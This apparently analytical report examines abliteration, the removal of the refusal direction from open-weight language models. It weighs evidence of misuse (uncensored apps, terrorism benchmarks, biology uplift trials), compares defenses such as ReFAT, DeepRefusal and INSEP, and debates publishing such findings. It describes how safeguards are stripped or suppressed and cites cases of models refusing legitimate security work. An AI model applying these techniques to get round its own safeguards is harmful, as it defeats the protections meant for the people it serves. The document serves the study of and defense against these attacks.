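Lin and colleagues started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services. They narrowed these to 188 that appeared to provide uncensored text, and could identify the models behind 65 of those. Of the 65, 52 ran on models without safeguards. Adult role-play was the most common service among the 52, with 37 applications. Fifteen offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered adult storytelling. Some offered more than one service.

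These figures describe what the applications offered, not what customers did with them. The ten hacking services may have attracted criminals, security testers or both, and the researchers did not trace an attack to any of them. About 71% of the applications could also use a closed model or one with its safeguards in place.

The most serious case is the role-play service with over 14,000 active users, which reportedly hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service prohibited such prompts and had begun removing them, but some users found ways around the rules. Lin and colleagues identified two of the service's models as renamed open models without safeguards. This is evidence of actual use, and a model that still refused would probably have prevented some of it.

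The researchers also examined 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used models without safeguards. Most had benign purposes, but the researchers classed 14 as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling.

Researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Twenty promoted applications, and the other twelve gave advice on building them. Some sellers claimed to be using GPT-J-6B, an early base model that would have had no refusal training to remove.

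However, sellers' claims are not very reliable. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals in 2026 as having "no filters, no guardrails". Security researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a hosted model from xAI. An "uncensored" service may therefore not use a model modified to remove refusal.

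Abliteration probably accounted for only a small part of what Lin and colleagues found. They identified 548 abliterated models among their 11,598, or 4.7%. That share is misleadingly low, because 8,647 of the models were compressed copies of other models, and some of the originals may have been abliterated ones. If the copies are left out, the researchers found 1,620 models that people had trained or fine-tuned, 744 that they had merged from other models, and the 548 abliterated ones:

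$$\frac{548}{1{,}620 + 744 + 548} \approx 19\%$$

Abliteration has become much more common since then, so its share of misuse may have grown too.

### Talk, attempts and completed harm

In a May 2026 story for WXXI News, NPR's reporters gave examples of people using or seeking altered models. X users claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, someone asked how to get around a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic, the automated abliteration tool. In a pro-ISIS chat room, a user claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States.

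The pornography is the only case that involves a claimed use of an abliterated model, and whether it harmed anyone depends on what it showed. The forum exchange, a question and an answer, suggests that some would-be fraudsters know about abliteration, but NPR does not report that anyone followed the advice.

The chat-room example is also uncertain. The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) says only that the user "allegedly" questioned the AI. Even if the user did, "uncensored" could mean an abliterated model, a fine-tuned one or a jailbroken hosted one.

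LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-identified Nazi turned a model stripped of its refusals into a chatbot with its own persona and sold it for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered dangerous questions when researchers tested it. The article does not identify a customer who used it in a plot, although LBC's headline claims that extremists are stripping chatbots to help plan attacks.

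Tech Against Terrorism, the group that found the chatbot, also tracks public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. One was a November 2025 car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi that killed at least a dozen people. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), an engineer linked to the plot had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. This case is evidence that AI can feature in a deadly plot, but not that stripped models are to blame, because ChatGPT is a hosted service with safeguards. It also does not show that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

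| Case | Kind of model | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scam-call question on a forum (WXXI News) | Abliteration tool recommended | Talk |
| Pro-ISIS chat room (WXXI News, Counter Extremism Project) | "Uncensored", method unknown | Claimed attempt to get help |
| Neo-Nazi chatbot (LBC) | Stripped, method not stated | A product on sale |
| Role-play service (Lin and colleagues) | Without safeguards | Actual use, including abusive content |
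| Delhi car bombing (The National) | Hosted, with safeguards | Completed attack in which a plotter had used AI |

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* adds that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models it tested for its October 2026 report, apart from the neo-Nazi chatbot. Similarly, Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) describes terrorist adoption of generative AI as relatively slow and finds that groups had experimented with it mainly to improve things they already did.

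The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. A case would normally become public only if the police caught the person, found the model and disclosed that they had found it. Hosted services keep logs that investigators can request, so public cases probably overrepresent hosted models. Court cases also describe events from months or years earlier, and the easiest tools for removing refusal became popular only in 2026.

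### A terrorism benchmark

Asking models for help is a more direct way to learn what they will do once their refusal has been removed. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. Its founder and executive director, Adam Hadley, oversees the benchmark. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 25 unmodified models and two abliterated ones. Each question came with a harmful, neutral or harmless stated purpose.

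The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But as Tech Against Terrorism reports, around a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Two models out of 27 cannot account for most of that. If each model gave the same number of responses, and every compliant answer from the abliterated models counted as usable help, the average for the other 25 would be:

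$$\frac{27 \times 0.33 - 0.89 - 1.00}{25} \approx 0.28$$

A user who switched from a typical unmodified model to one of the abliterated ones would therefore get help about 61 or 72 percentage points more often. This difference is large, but smaller than the abliterated models' rates of 89% and 100%. It would be smaller still if some of their answers were not useful.

The difference is also smaller for someone willing to lie about their purpose. Changing the stated purpose of a request to research, but not its technical content, raised compliance across the pilot from 17% to 42%. In 15% of responses, the model warned the user and then answered anyway.

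The pilot used single questions in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak, and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had listed. The group calls the results a conservative floor. This is reasonable for how often the models can be persuaded to answer, since a persistent user would get more answers. It is less clear for how much the answers would help an attacker, because nobody tried to use them.

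Hadley's organization also has a stake in the subject, because it offers to work with AI developers on testing and wants governments and companies to fund independent benchmarks, including its own. Other researchers should check the grading, especially the judgment that an answer was more useful than a web search, though the organization's stake is no reason to dismiss the results.

A larger edition of the test followed in October 2026. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the researchers gave each model 627 requests and ranked 134 of the models. Of these, 81 gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave some useful advice. All 13 abliterated models failed the test.

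Failure is a low bar, however. According to CBS News, one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough, as was a score below 90 out of 100. Suppose 500 of the requests counted toward the first rule and a model answered one in a thousand of them, at random. Its chance of failing would be:

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

The scores are more informative because they show how far a model changed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal score of 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterward. For a model that refused this reliably, removing refusal accounts for nearly all the help it later gives. But an attacker can choose among many models, so the most useful comparison is between the abliterated model and the best alternative the attacker could easily use.

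The user's stated purpose affected the models' answers in this edition too. They gave usable answers to 1.9% of requests from a self-described terrorist and 16.9% from a self-described safety researcher. Hadley told The National that a model like this "has been made polite", not safe. Both rates are well below those in the pilot, but the questions and models differed, so the lower rates don't show that safeguards improved.

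CBS News also reports that the group found over 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, more than double the highest earlier count. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, welcomed the benchmark but told CBS that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful". He pointed out that his company had turned to Chinese open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers after leading closed models refused to help. This is a good example of how excessive refusal can hinder legitimate work, but it is weaker evidence for the value of abliteration, because he did not say that anyone had removed those models' safeguards.

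### The search-engine objection

Critics of these warnings point out that dangerous information was available before language models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, made a version of this argument to NPR, comparing an AI model to a search engine and saying that criminals use such models because they are tools. If a person could find the same information online, the model would not add much risk.

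The objection is really about uplift, which compares what someone can do with a model to what they could do without it:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with model}) - P(\text{success without model})$$

A dangerous-looking answer might provide no uplift if the same person would have found it in an afternoon without the model. But even when the information is public, the model might raise the person's chance of success by saving them time or correcting a mistake.

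Hadley bases his reply partly on a pilot in which his team ran web searches equivalent to each request, gathered what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer against that material. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond it. This comparison is better than counting alarming answers, but it depends on how good the searches were. A determined person might find more by searching for weeks, reading specialist books or asking someone with experience. The count of 15 also does not measure how often those models gave such answers.

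He also argues that the objection wrongly assumes a single piece of information makes the difference. In his view, a model can help an isolated person by answering a long series of small questions, resolving doubts and encouraging them to continue. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the counterterrorism research center NCITE, told NPR's reporters for WXXI News that this encouragement worried him more than the information did. Hunter had seen abliterated models respond cheerfully to plans for violence.

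This is plausible, and a search engine doesn't work this way. However, the pilot tested only single questions, not long conversations, so it provides little evidence for this part of the reply. To test it, researchers would have to compare how people's intentions change over many conversations, which would be hard to do ethically with anyone at real risk of violence.

Someone who cannot get a model with refusal removed can still use search engines and try the many unmodified models that sometimes answer harmful requests. The marginal risk from removing refusal is what the modified model adds to these sources combined.

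### Trials with novices

Researchers can test whether a model's answers help people do something difficult by giving the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks that modeled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be non-hazardous.

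The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Hong and colleagues state that the models' safety classifiers, which screen inputs or outputs for dangerous material, were not enabled. They do not say that anyone had removed the models' trained refusals, so these were presumably intact. Because the tasks used harmless materials, refusals may not have been much of an obstacle anyway. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much a fairly cooperative model helps a novice than of what removing refusal adds.

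The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people perform worse.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

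The result for cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, was more favorable to the models but fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with models also progressed further on average. They reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate than participants without models. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage or with more than a doubling.

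The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but very few participants in either group finished. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices may not notice such errors. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practiced users might do better.

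Novices gained much more on written and computer-based problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 participants and found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

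Together the studies suggest that mid-2025 models made it much easier for novices to answer biology questions, and perhaps somewhat easier to do laboratory work. Benchmarks that grade written answers, such as Tech Against Terrorism's, may therefore overstate how much a model helps with physical tasks. They probably overstate it less for fraud, propaganda or malicious code, where text is often most of what the person needs.

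Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses despite safeguards. A model stripped of refusal might have added little for questions like these, because ordinary models already answered them. Neither study compared a stripped model with its original, which would be the best way to measure the uplift from removing refusal.

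### How far open models lag behind

Removing refusal matters more in a more capable model, so its importance depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to WXXI News, Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. Tech Against Terrorism said in its October report that some abliterated models were "mere months" behind. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that open-weight models are "almost as good" as the leading ones.

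These estimates are rough, and the lag can vary by subject. A model can be close to the leaders on general tests but well behind them at something dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer released its weights later that month. It reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack test on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5.

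The lag largely determines when a dangerous ability becomes available without refusal:

$$t_{\text{stripped}} = t_{\text{closed}} + L + s$$

Here *t*<sub>closed</sub> is when a closed model first has the ability, *L* is the lag before an open-weight model matches it, and *s* is the time someone takes to remove refusal from that model. CBS News reports that abliterated versions of popular models appear within three days of release. If *L* is 10 months and *s* is three days, removing refusal adds about 1% to the delay. Refusal training in an open-weight model therefore adds very little delay unless developers can make it much harder to remove.

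NPR reports that companies can use advanced closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software in the months before open models catch up and attackers have similar tools. Using the delay to prepare defenses works better for software than for biology or explosives, where there may be nothing comparable to patch. The delay may also be longer for people without the hardware to run the largest models.

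The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used the best closed models of mid-2025. Open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year, so they should have reached roughly the same general level by mid-2026. The trial's results are therefore a rough guide to what a novice could have done in a laboratory with a stripped model at that time, which was probably a little more than with the internet alone. They are a poor guide to models released since, whose stripped versions will also improve.

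## Experiments in making refusal harder to remove

The discovery of the refusal direction also gave developers a specific weakness to fix. By September 2024, three months after Arditi and colleagues published their paper, other researchers were training models to keep refusing after the direction was removed. Later defenses spread refusal over longer answers or make the direction harder to calculate. Most did well against the removal method they were designed to stop, but some did badly when other researchers tested them or when the attacker adapted.

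### Training with the direction removed

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns, so that it learns to withstand the attack. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the refusal direction. Its method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests and ablates the direction in some of the training examples. In the toy model from earlier sections, ablation moves a harmful request from (4, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), and the model has to learn to refuse it from what remains. Activations change during training, so the researchers recalculated the direction every few steps.

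The table shows how often three chat models, with the refusal direction ablated, gave harmful answers to 400 harmful requests. The rates are averages over three automatic judges.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows results for models trained on the same examples without the ablation. In Llama and Mistral, most of the improvement came from ablating the direction during training, but in Gemma about two-thirds of it came from the extra refusal training. Scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, changed by less than one point. With the direction ablated, the retrained Llama often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused.

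ReFAT also took much less computation than earlier adversarial training, which had to search for a new attack at each step. One earlier method needed 2,566 passes through the model per training step, while ReFAT averaged 1.5 because knowing the refusal direction let the researchers skip the search.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, a less predictable version of this training. DeepRefusal ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, which exposes the model to many kinds of partial damage. It also trains the model to return to refusing after its answer has begun to comply, because ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

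With the direction ablated, the training reduced harmful answers from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B. Llama 2 7B was harder to protect, and its rate fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. Mistral 7B still answered 73.5% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, down from 86.5%. Xie and colleagues report that attack success fell by about 95%, which is a fair average, but the reductions in these last two cases were much smaller.

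They also attacked the retrained Llama 3 with directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, which the training had not used. The model gave no harmful answers, so the protection, at least in that model, covered more than the one direction removed during training.

Ablation during training also made Llama 3 refuse more harmless questions that were chosen to sound risky. It refused 20% of them without ablation, 28.5% at the researchers' preferred rate, and 49.5% with constant ablation. Its score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94, though ordinary refusal training accounted for most of that fall.

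Yu and colleagues recalculated the direction throughout training, while Xie and colleagues fixed it in advance. When Xie and colleagues tried recalculating it, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests, compared with 0.2% when the direction was fixed. They were testing a variant of their own method, not repeating ReFAT, but the result suggests that success depends on details a developer could easily get wrong.

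### Longer refusals

Refusals tend to be short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity was why a single direction could control them. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains why helping would be wrong. For example, the response to a request for phishing techniques briefly describes email spoofing before refusing.

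The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and then abliterated both the originals and the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Before abliteration, the fine-tuning had lowered each model's MMLU score by no more than about a point. Abliteration then left the fine-tuned models in worse condition than it left the originals. The fine-tuned Llama lost another 4.6 points, and about 11% of its answers were incoherent. This could deter people from trying to remove refusal from such a model, since they would get a damaged one that still mostly refused.

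The refusal figures are also uncertain because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted some garbled answers as refusals. But even if it miscounted every incoherent answer from Llama this way, the model's refusal rate would still be about 82%, four times that of the abliterated original.

The evidence for why the method works is weaker. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and found that abliteration shrank it less in the fine-tuned models. They take this to explain why those models kept refusing. However, the original Llama still had a distance of 83 after abliteration, while the fine-tuned Llama had only 75 before abliteration. If a larger distance were enough to keep a model refusing, the abliterated original should have refused more. Distances in two separately trained models may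 not be comparable, but then they can't support the explanation either.

### Making the direction harder to find

These defenses prepare a model to lose its refusal direction, but leave the difference between harmful and harmless requests in place, so an attacker can calculate a new direction from the defended model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to remove that difference. The researchers, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, measured how far apart the two kinds of request are along the direction between their averages:

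$$\text{separability} = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here *m* is the average component along the direction and *v* is the variance, which measures how much individual requests vary around that average. In the toy model, the averages were 7 and 2. If both variances are 1, the separability is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training moved the averages to 4.6 and 4.4, the separability would fall to 0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.02, and a direction calculated from the averages would mostly reflect chance.

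A model could reach low separability by losing its ability to refuse. To prevent this, INSEP also trains the model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Its refusals then have to depend on something other than the direction that abliteration removes.

The researchers checked this in Llama 3.2 1B. In the original model, a random harmful request had a larger component along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After the defensive training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model retained information about harm. Ablating this second direction did not make the defended model comply, which fits the evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate.

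Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four methods of editing the weights and one attack that starts the model's answer for it. Counting harmful answers was not enough, because a broken model gives few of them. They therefore combined three quantities:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \text{behavior} \times \text{knowledge}$$

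Harm is the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Behavior is the lowest of three shares: coherent answers, answers that address the question, and harmless requests the model doesn't refuse. Knowledge is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps.

On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP left harm at 0.075, behavior at 0.936 and knowledge intact, for a score of about 0.87. AMRA, a defense that disguises the refusal signal, had slightly lower harm, at 0.063, but scored 0.42 because the model kept 85% of its knowledge and only 53% of its answers addressed the question. The undefended model scored 0.47.

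The next table gives averages across the models with no defense and with each of four of the seven defenses. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training without using the refusal direction.

| Defense | Harm (lower is better) | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 |
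| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 |

Latent adversarial training brought harm down to 0.003 in one model, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests.

INSEP has a large lead, but its designers also designed the test. They ran the other defenses with their published default settings, and found that tuning could raise a defense's score on Qwen2.5 7B by as much as 0.32. The best of the tuned defenses scored 0.763, still below INSEP. The comparison also left out DeepRefusal and the longer refusals, which had some of the best results in their own papers.

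### Passing one test and failing another

ReFAT sharply reduced harmful answers in its original paper, but in the new comparison it scored worse than no defense on five of the eight models. It helped on the other three, including Mistral 7B, which both studies used in some version. The default settings may not suit the newer models. A developer who relied on the 2024 results could have ended up with a model that was easier to strip of refusal than an undefended one.

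The original tests were too narrow to reveal this. According to Brugere and colleagues, each earlier defense against abliteration had been tested against at most one such attack and on no more than five models.

A defense can pass such a test without making refusal much more durable. If training ablates one direction, the model may learn to refuse using another, which a different method could find. A defense that hides the difference between two averages may do nothing against a method that doesn't use averages. Attackers also have an advantage because the developer has to choose a defense before release, and they can then study the finished model and keep trying.

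*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defense that gives the model a strong but irrelevant signal that appears when it reads a harmful request. The usual calculation of the refusal direction then picks out this decoy, and ablating the decoy leaves refusal mostly intact. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and doesn't require retraining the model.

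The decoy cut the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 8B from 85% to 1.8%. When the attacker knew about the defense and adapted to it, the rate rose to 65%. The best retrained model in the comparison did only slightly better, at 58%.

Muhamed and colleagues found a smaller gap with Heretic, the automated tool, which succeeded 88.7% of the time without the decoy and 18% with it. The decoy may therefore help against people who run a standard program and give up if it fails, though it does little against a determined specialist.

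INSEP's designers acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. They did test it against fine-tuning, where it made almost no difference. After 100 steps of harmful training, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the other defenses did much better (the best scored 0.705), and four of the seven scored slightly worse than no defense.

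Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defenses built to resist harmful fine-tuning could fail against other, simpler attacks.

### Building safety into pre-training

All of these defenses are meant to protect a behavior that the model learned late in training. Developers could instead change what it learns in pre-training, before it becomes an assistant.

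In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety measures in the pre-training data survive abliteration. They used versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that other researchers had trained on different data. The data for one version contained only text that classifiers rated safe. The data for others also included unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material, tags marking harmful content, example refusals, or a combination of these.

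Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration, and ChatGPT-5 judged which answers were refusals. Filtering out unsafe text was not enough by itself to preserve refusals. The version with rewritten text refused the largest number of harmful prompts before abliteration but stopped refusing many of them afterward. Adding tags or example refusals reduced this loss, and the version with all the measures lost the least.

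This suggests that a mix of safety measures makes refusal more durable than any one of them, but the study used only 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The attack may also have been weak. It removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, whereas the stripped Qwen3 in Fafuła's investment study rarely refused. A stronger attack might have removed more refusals from the SmolLM2 versions.

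Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure the value of filtering, because filtering lowers the chance that a model's answer is usable, whereas refusal training lowers the chance that the model answers at all. A filtered model that stops refusing might still be unable to give a dangerous answer.

In O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data resisted long retraining on the missing biology, which is evidence for the second effect. The experiment did not test abliteration, because these models had no refusal training to remove. But abliteration adds no knowledge, so it should not restore what a model never learned.

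Filtering therefore protects even against a person who has the weights and has already removed the refusals, but it works for a much smaller range of harms than refusal does. A developer can leave most specialist writing on pathogens out of the training data and still have a useful model. But the clearest evidence of misuse concerns sexual role-play, which relies on ordinary skill with language, as do most fraud and propaganda. No filter could remove that skill and still leave a model that is useful for tasks such as writing email.

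The filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so only organizations that train their own models can use it. By contrast, a decoy can be added to someone else's finished model in two minutes.

### Diagnosing attacks and reducing needless refusals

The refusal direction has also helped researchers understand prompt attacks. In the 2024 suffix analysis, the component of the model's activations along this direction fell when an adversarial suffix worked, but it was unclear whether the fall caused the success. Yu and colleagues tested this using prompts that had succeeded against three models. The prompts came from four kinds of attack, including suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks. All four kinds shifted the models' activations away from refusal by much more than chance would explain.

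They then restored the component to the level it usually has when the same requests are made without the attack. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, and the models' writing did not get noticeably worse. This is good but not conclusive evidence that quite different attacks succeed by suppressing the same signal. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might block an attack that had worked in some other way.

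The finding is useful for hosted models, whose users can change only the prompt. A company could monitor activations for requests that the model represents as harmful but that don't raise the refusal signal, and check those more closely. It could also train the model to resist suppression of that signal. ReFAT lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 61.4% to 11.6% in Gemma 7B and from 27.1% to 13.3% in Llama 3 8B. Some suffixes still worked on the retrained Llama by getting it to use Italian or slang, perhaps because the researchers had calculated the refusal direction from conventional English requests.

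Ablation can also serve people who want to keep a model's safeguards. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues proposed ablating a single vector to reduce false refusals, in which a model turns down a question that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The method is meant to leave the model's other refusals intact.

This method depends on false and genuine refusals having sufficiently different directions. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of refusal do differ, but that most of them overlap. A developer who corrected false refusals this way would therefore need to check that the model still refused harmful requests.

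A model that refused fewer harmless questions could reduce the demand for stripped models, because some people download them only to get answers to such questions.

### Attackers and defenders compared

For open-weight models, people who remove safeguards have so far gained more from the discovery of the refusal direction than people who build safeguards. Abliteration works on many released models, and free software lets people with little expertise use it. Researchers have tested defenses mostly by modifying models of 14 billion parameters or fewer after the developers had released them. Anyone who wants to remove refusal from one of those models can start from the undefended original. A defense protects an open-weight model only if the developer builds it in before the first release.

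There is little sign yet that developers have succeeded in making refusal harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that refusal is not always harder to remove from newer releases than from the ones they replaced.

Even a perfect defense against abliteration would only return open-weight models to roughly the position they were in before the finding. People who wanted a model with refusal removed would go back to fine-tuning, which was already cheap. Having to fine-tune would be a real obstacle for hobbyists with no harmful example answers to train on.

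Defenders have gained more where the attacker has no access to the weights. Someone using a hosted model can't ablate the refusal direction, but the model's developer can use it to study attacks and train against them much more efficiently than before. The evidence comes from small open-weight models, and it is unclear how well it carries over to the leading hosted systems.

Defenses for open-weight models could still improve. DeepRefusal took about 45 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so the computing required is unlikely to stop a developer from adding a defense of this kind. INSEP's results across eight models are the most promising so far, but independent researchers still need to test whether they hold against attacks designed to defeat it. Even if they do, a developer would need a separate defense against fine-tuning, and for the most dangerous subjects the best one available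 is to leave the knowledge out of the model.

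## Arguments over publishing interpretability findings

The discovery of the refusal direction has so far helped people who remove safeguards from open-weight models more than people who build them. That alone does not show that publishing it was a mistake. For publication to have raised the overall risk of misuse, five claims all have to be true:

1. Interpretability researchers located a safeguard inside open-weight models.
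2. Their finding made the safeguard easier to remove than it already was.
3. More people therefore removed it, or used models from which someone else had removed it.
4. Some of those people caused harm that they would not otherwise have caused.
5. That harm is greater than the harm the finding has helped to prevent.

There is fairly good evidence about how the finding affected the supply of stripped models, and much less about whether it led to harm.

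### Locating a safeguard

The argument requires only that refusal can be located well enough to switch it off, and Arditi and colleagues did that. Later researchers found that many directions can control refusal, but removing it requires only one direction that works.

It is less clear how far this counts against interpretability research in general. Arditi and colleagues succeeded by comparing average activations, a technique they describe as established, and then testing what the result controlled, rather than by reverse engineering. The argument therefore applies mainly to research that finds a way to control a behavior developers want to protect, which much interpretability research does not do.

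But many researchers hope to find this kind of control. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as evidence that studying a model's internals can be practically useful. They had to remove the direction to show that refusal depends on it, so the same experiment also demonstrated the attack.

### The researchers' defense

In their paper's ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues consider whether their work enables new harm. They point out that people could already remove refusal from open-weight models by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their method is simpler, but do not believe it would "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. They also think that the models available in 2024 pose a relatively low risk of misuse, but that the risk could soon become significant as models improve. They think evidence that safeguards are weak would help policymakers and researchers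 prepare.

The point about fine-tuning applies well to people who could already fine-tune a model, but less well to hobbyists who had no harmful example answers to train on.

This argument also weakens the point about policy. If fine-tuning had already made refusal easy to remove, the paper added less risk, but it probably also added less to the warning that safeguards were weak. Qi and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues had both published that warning in 2023.

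The paper gave policymakers new information by showing that people could remove refusal without any harmful training examples. A government therefore could not rely on restricting collections of such examples to protect open-weight models. This is a narrower benefit than revealing a problem nobody knew about.

The defense is stronger on timing. It is safer to discover a weak safeguard while models can still do little harm, provided developers use the time to fix it. Two years later, there was little sign that developers had made refusal harder to remove, and the method could still be used on much more capable models. Arditi and colleagues could not have known how developers would respond, but the benefit they hoped for depended on that response.

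### Automated tools and the people who gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, provide a framework for judging whether a publication does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They argue that the people who gain most have enough skill to apply the research but not enough to discover it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone".

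When the refusal-direction paper came out, this group consisted of programmers who could adapt research code. Automated tools later brought in people with much less skill. The researchers' defense doesn't apply well to them because it compares two methods from a specialist's point of view. Someone who has never trained a model may be choosing between an automated program and no method at all, unless a suitable model with refusal already removed is available to download.

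The paper is only partly responsible for this, because other people wrote the popular tools and could have automated fine-tuning instead. But abliteration was easier to package as a tool because it requires no training.

Arditi and colleagues could have expected something like this. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that a publication without practical tools will often lead to further work that makes it easier to apply, and Arditi and colleagues had released code as well. Their claim of a marginal change is reasonable as a description of what the paper did for specialists in 2024, but it was too optimistic as a forecast of the paper's consequences.

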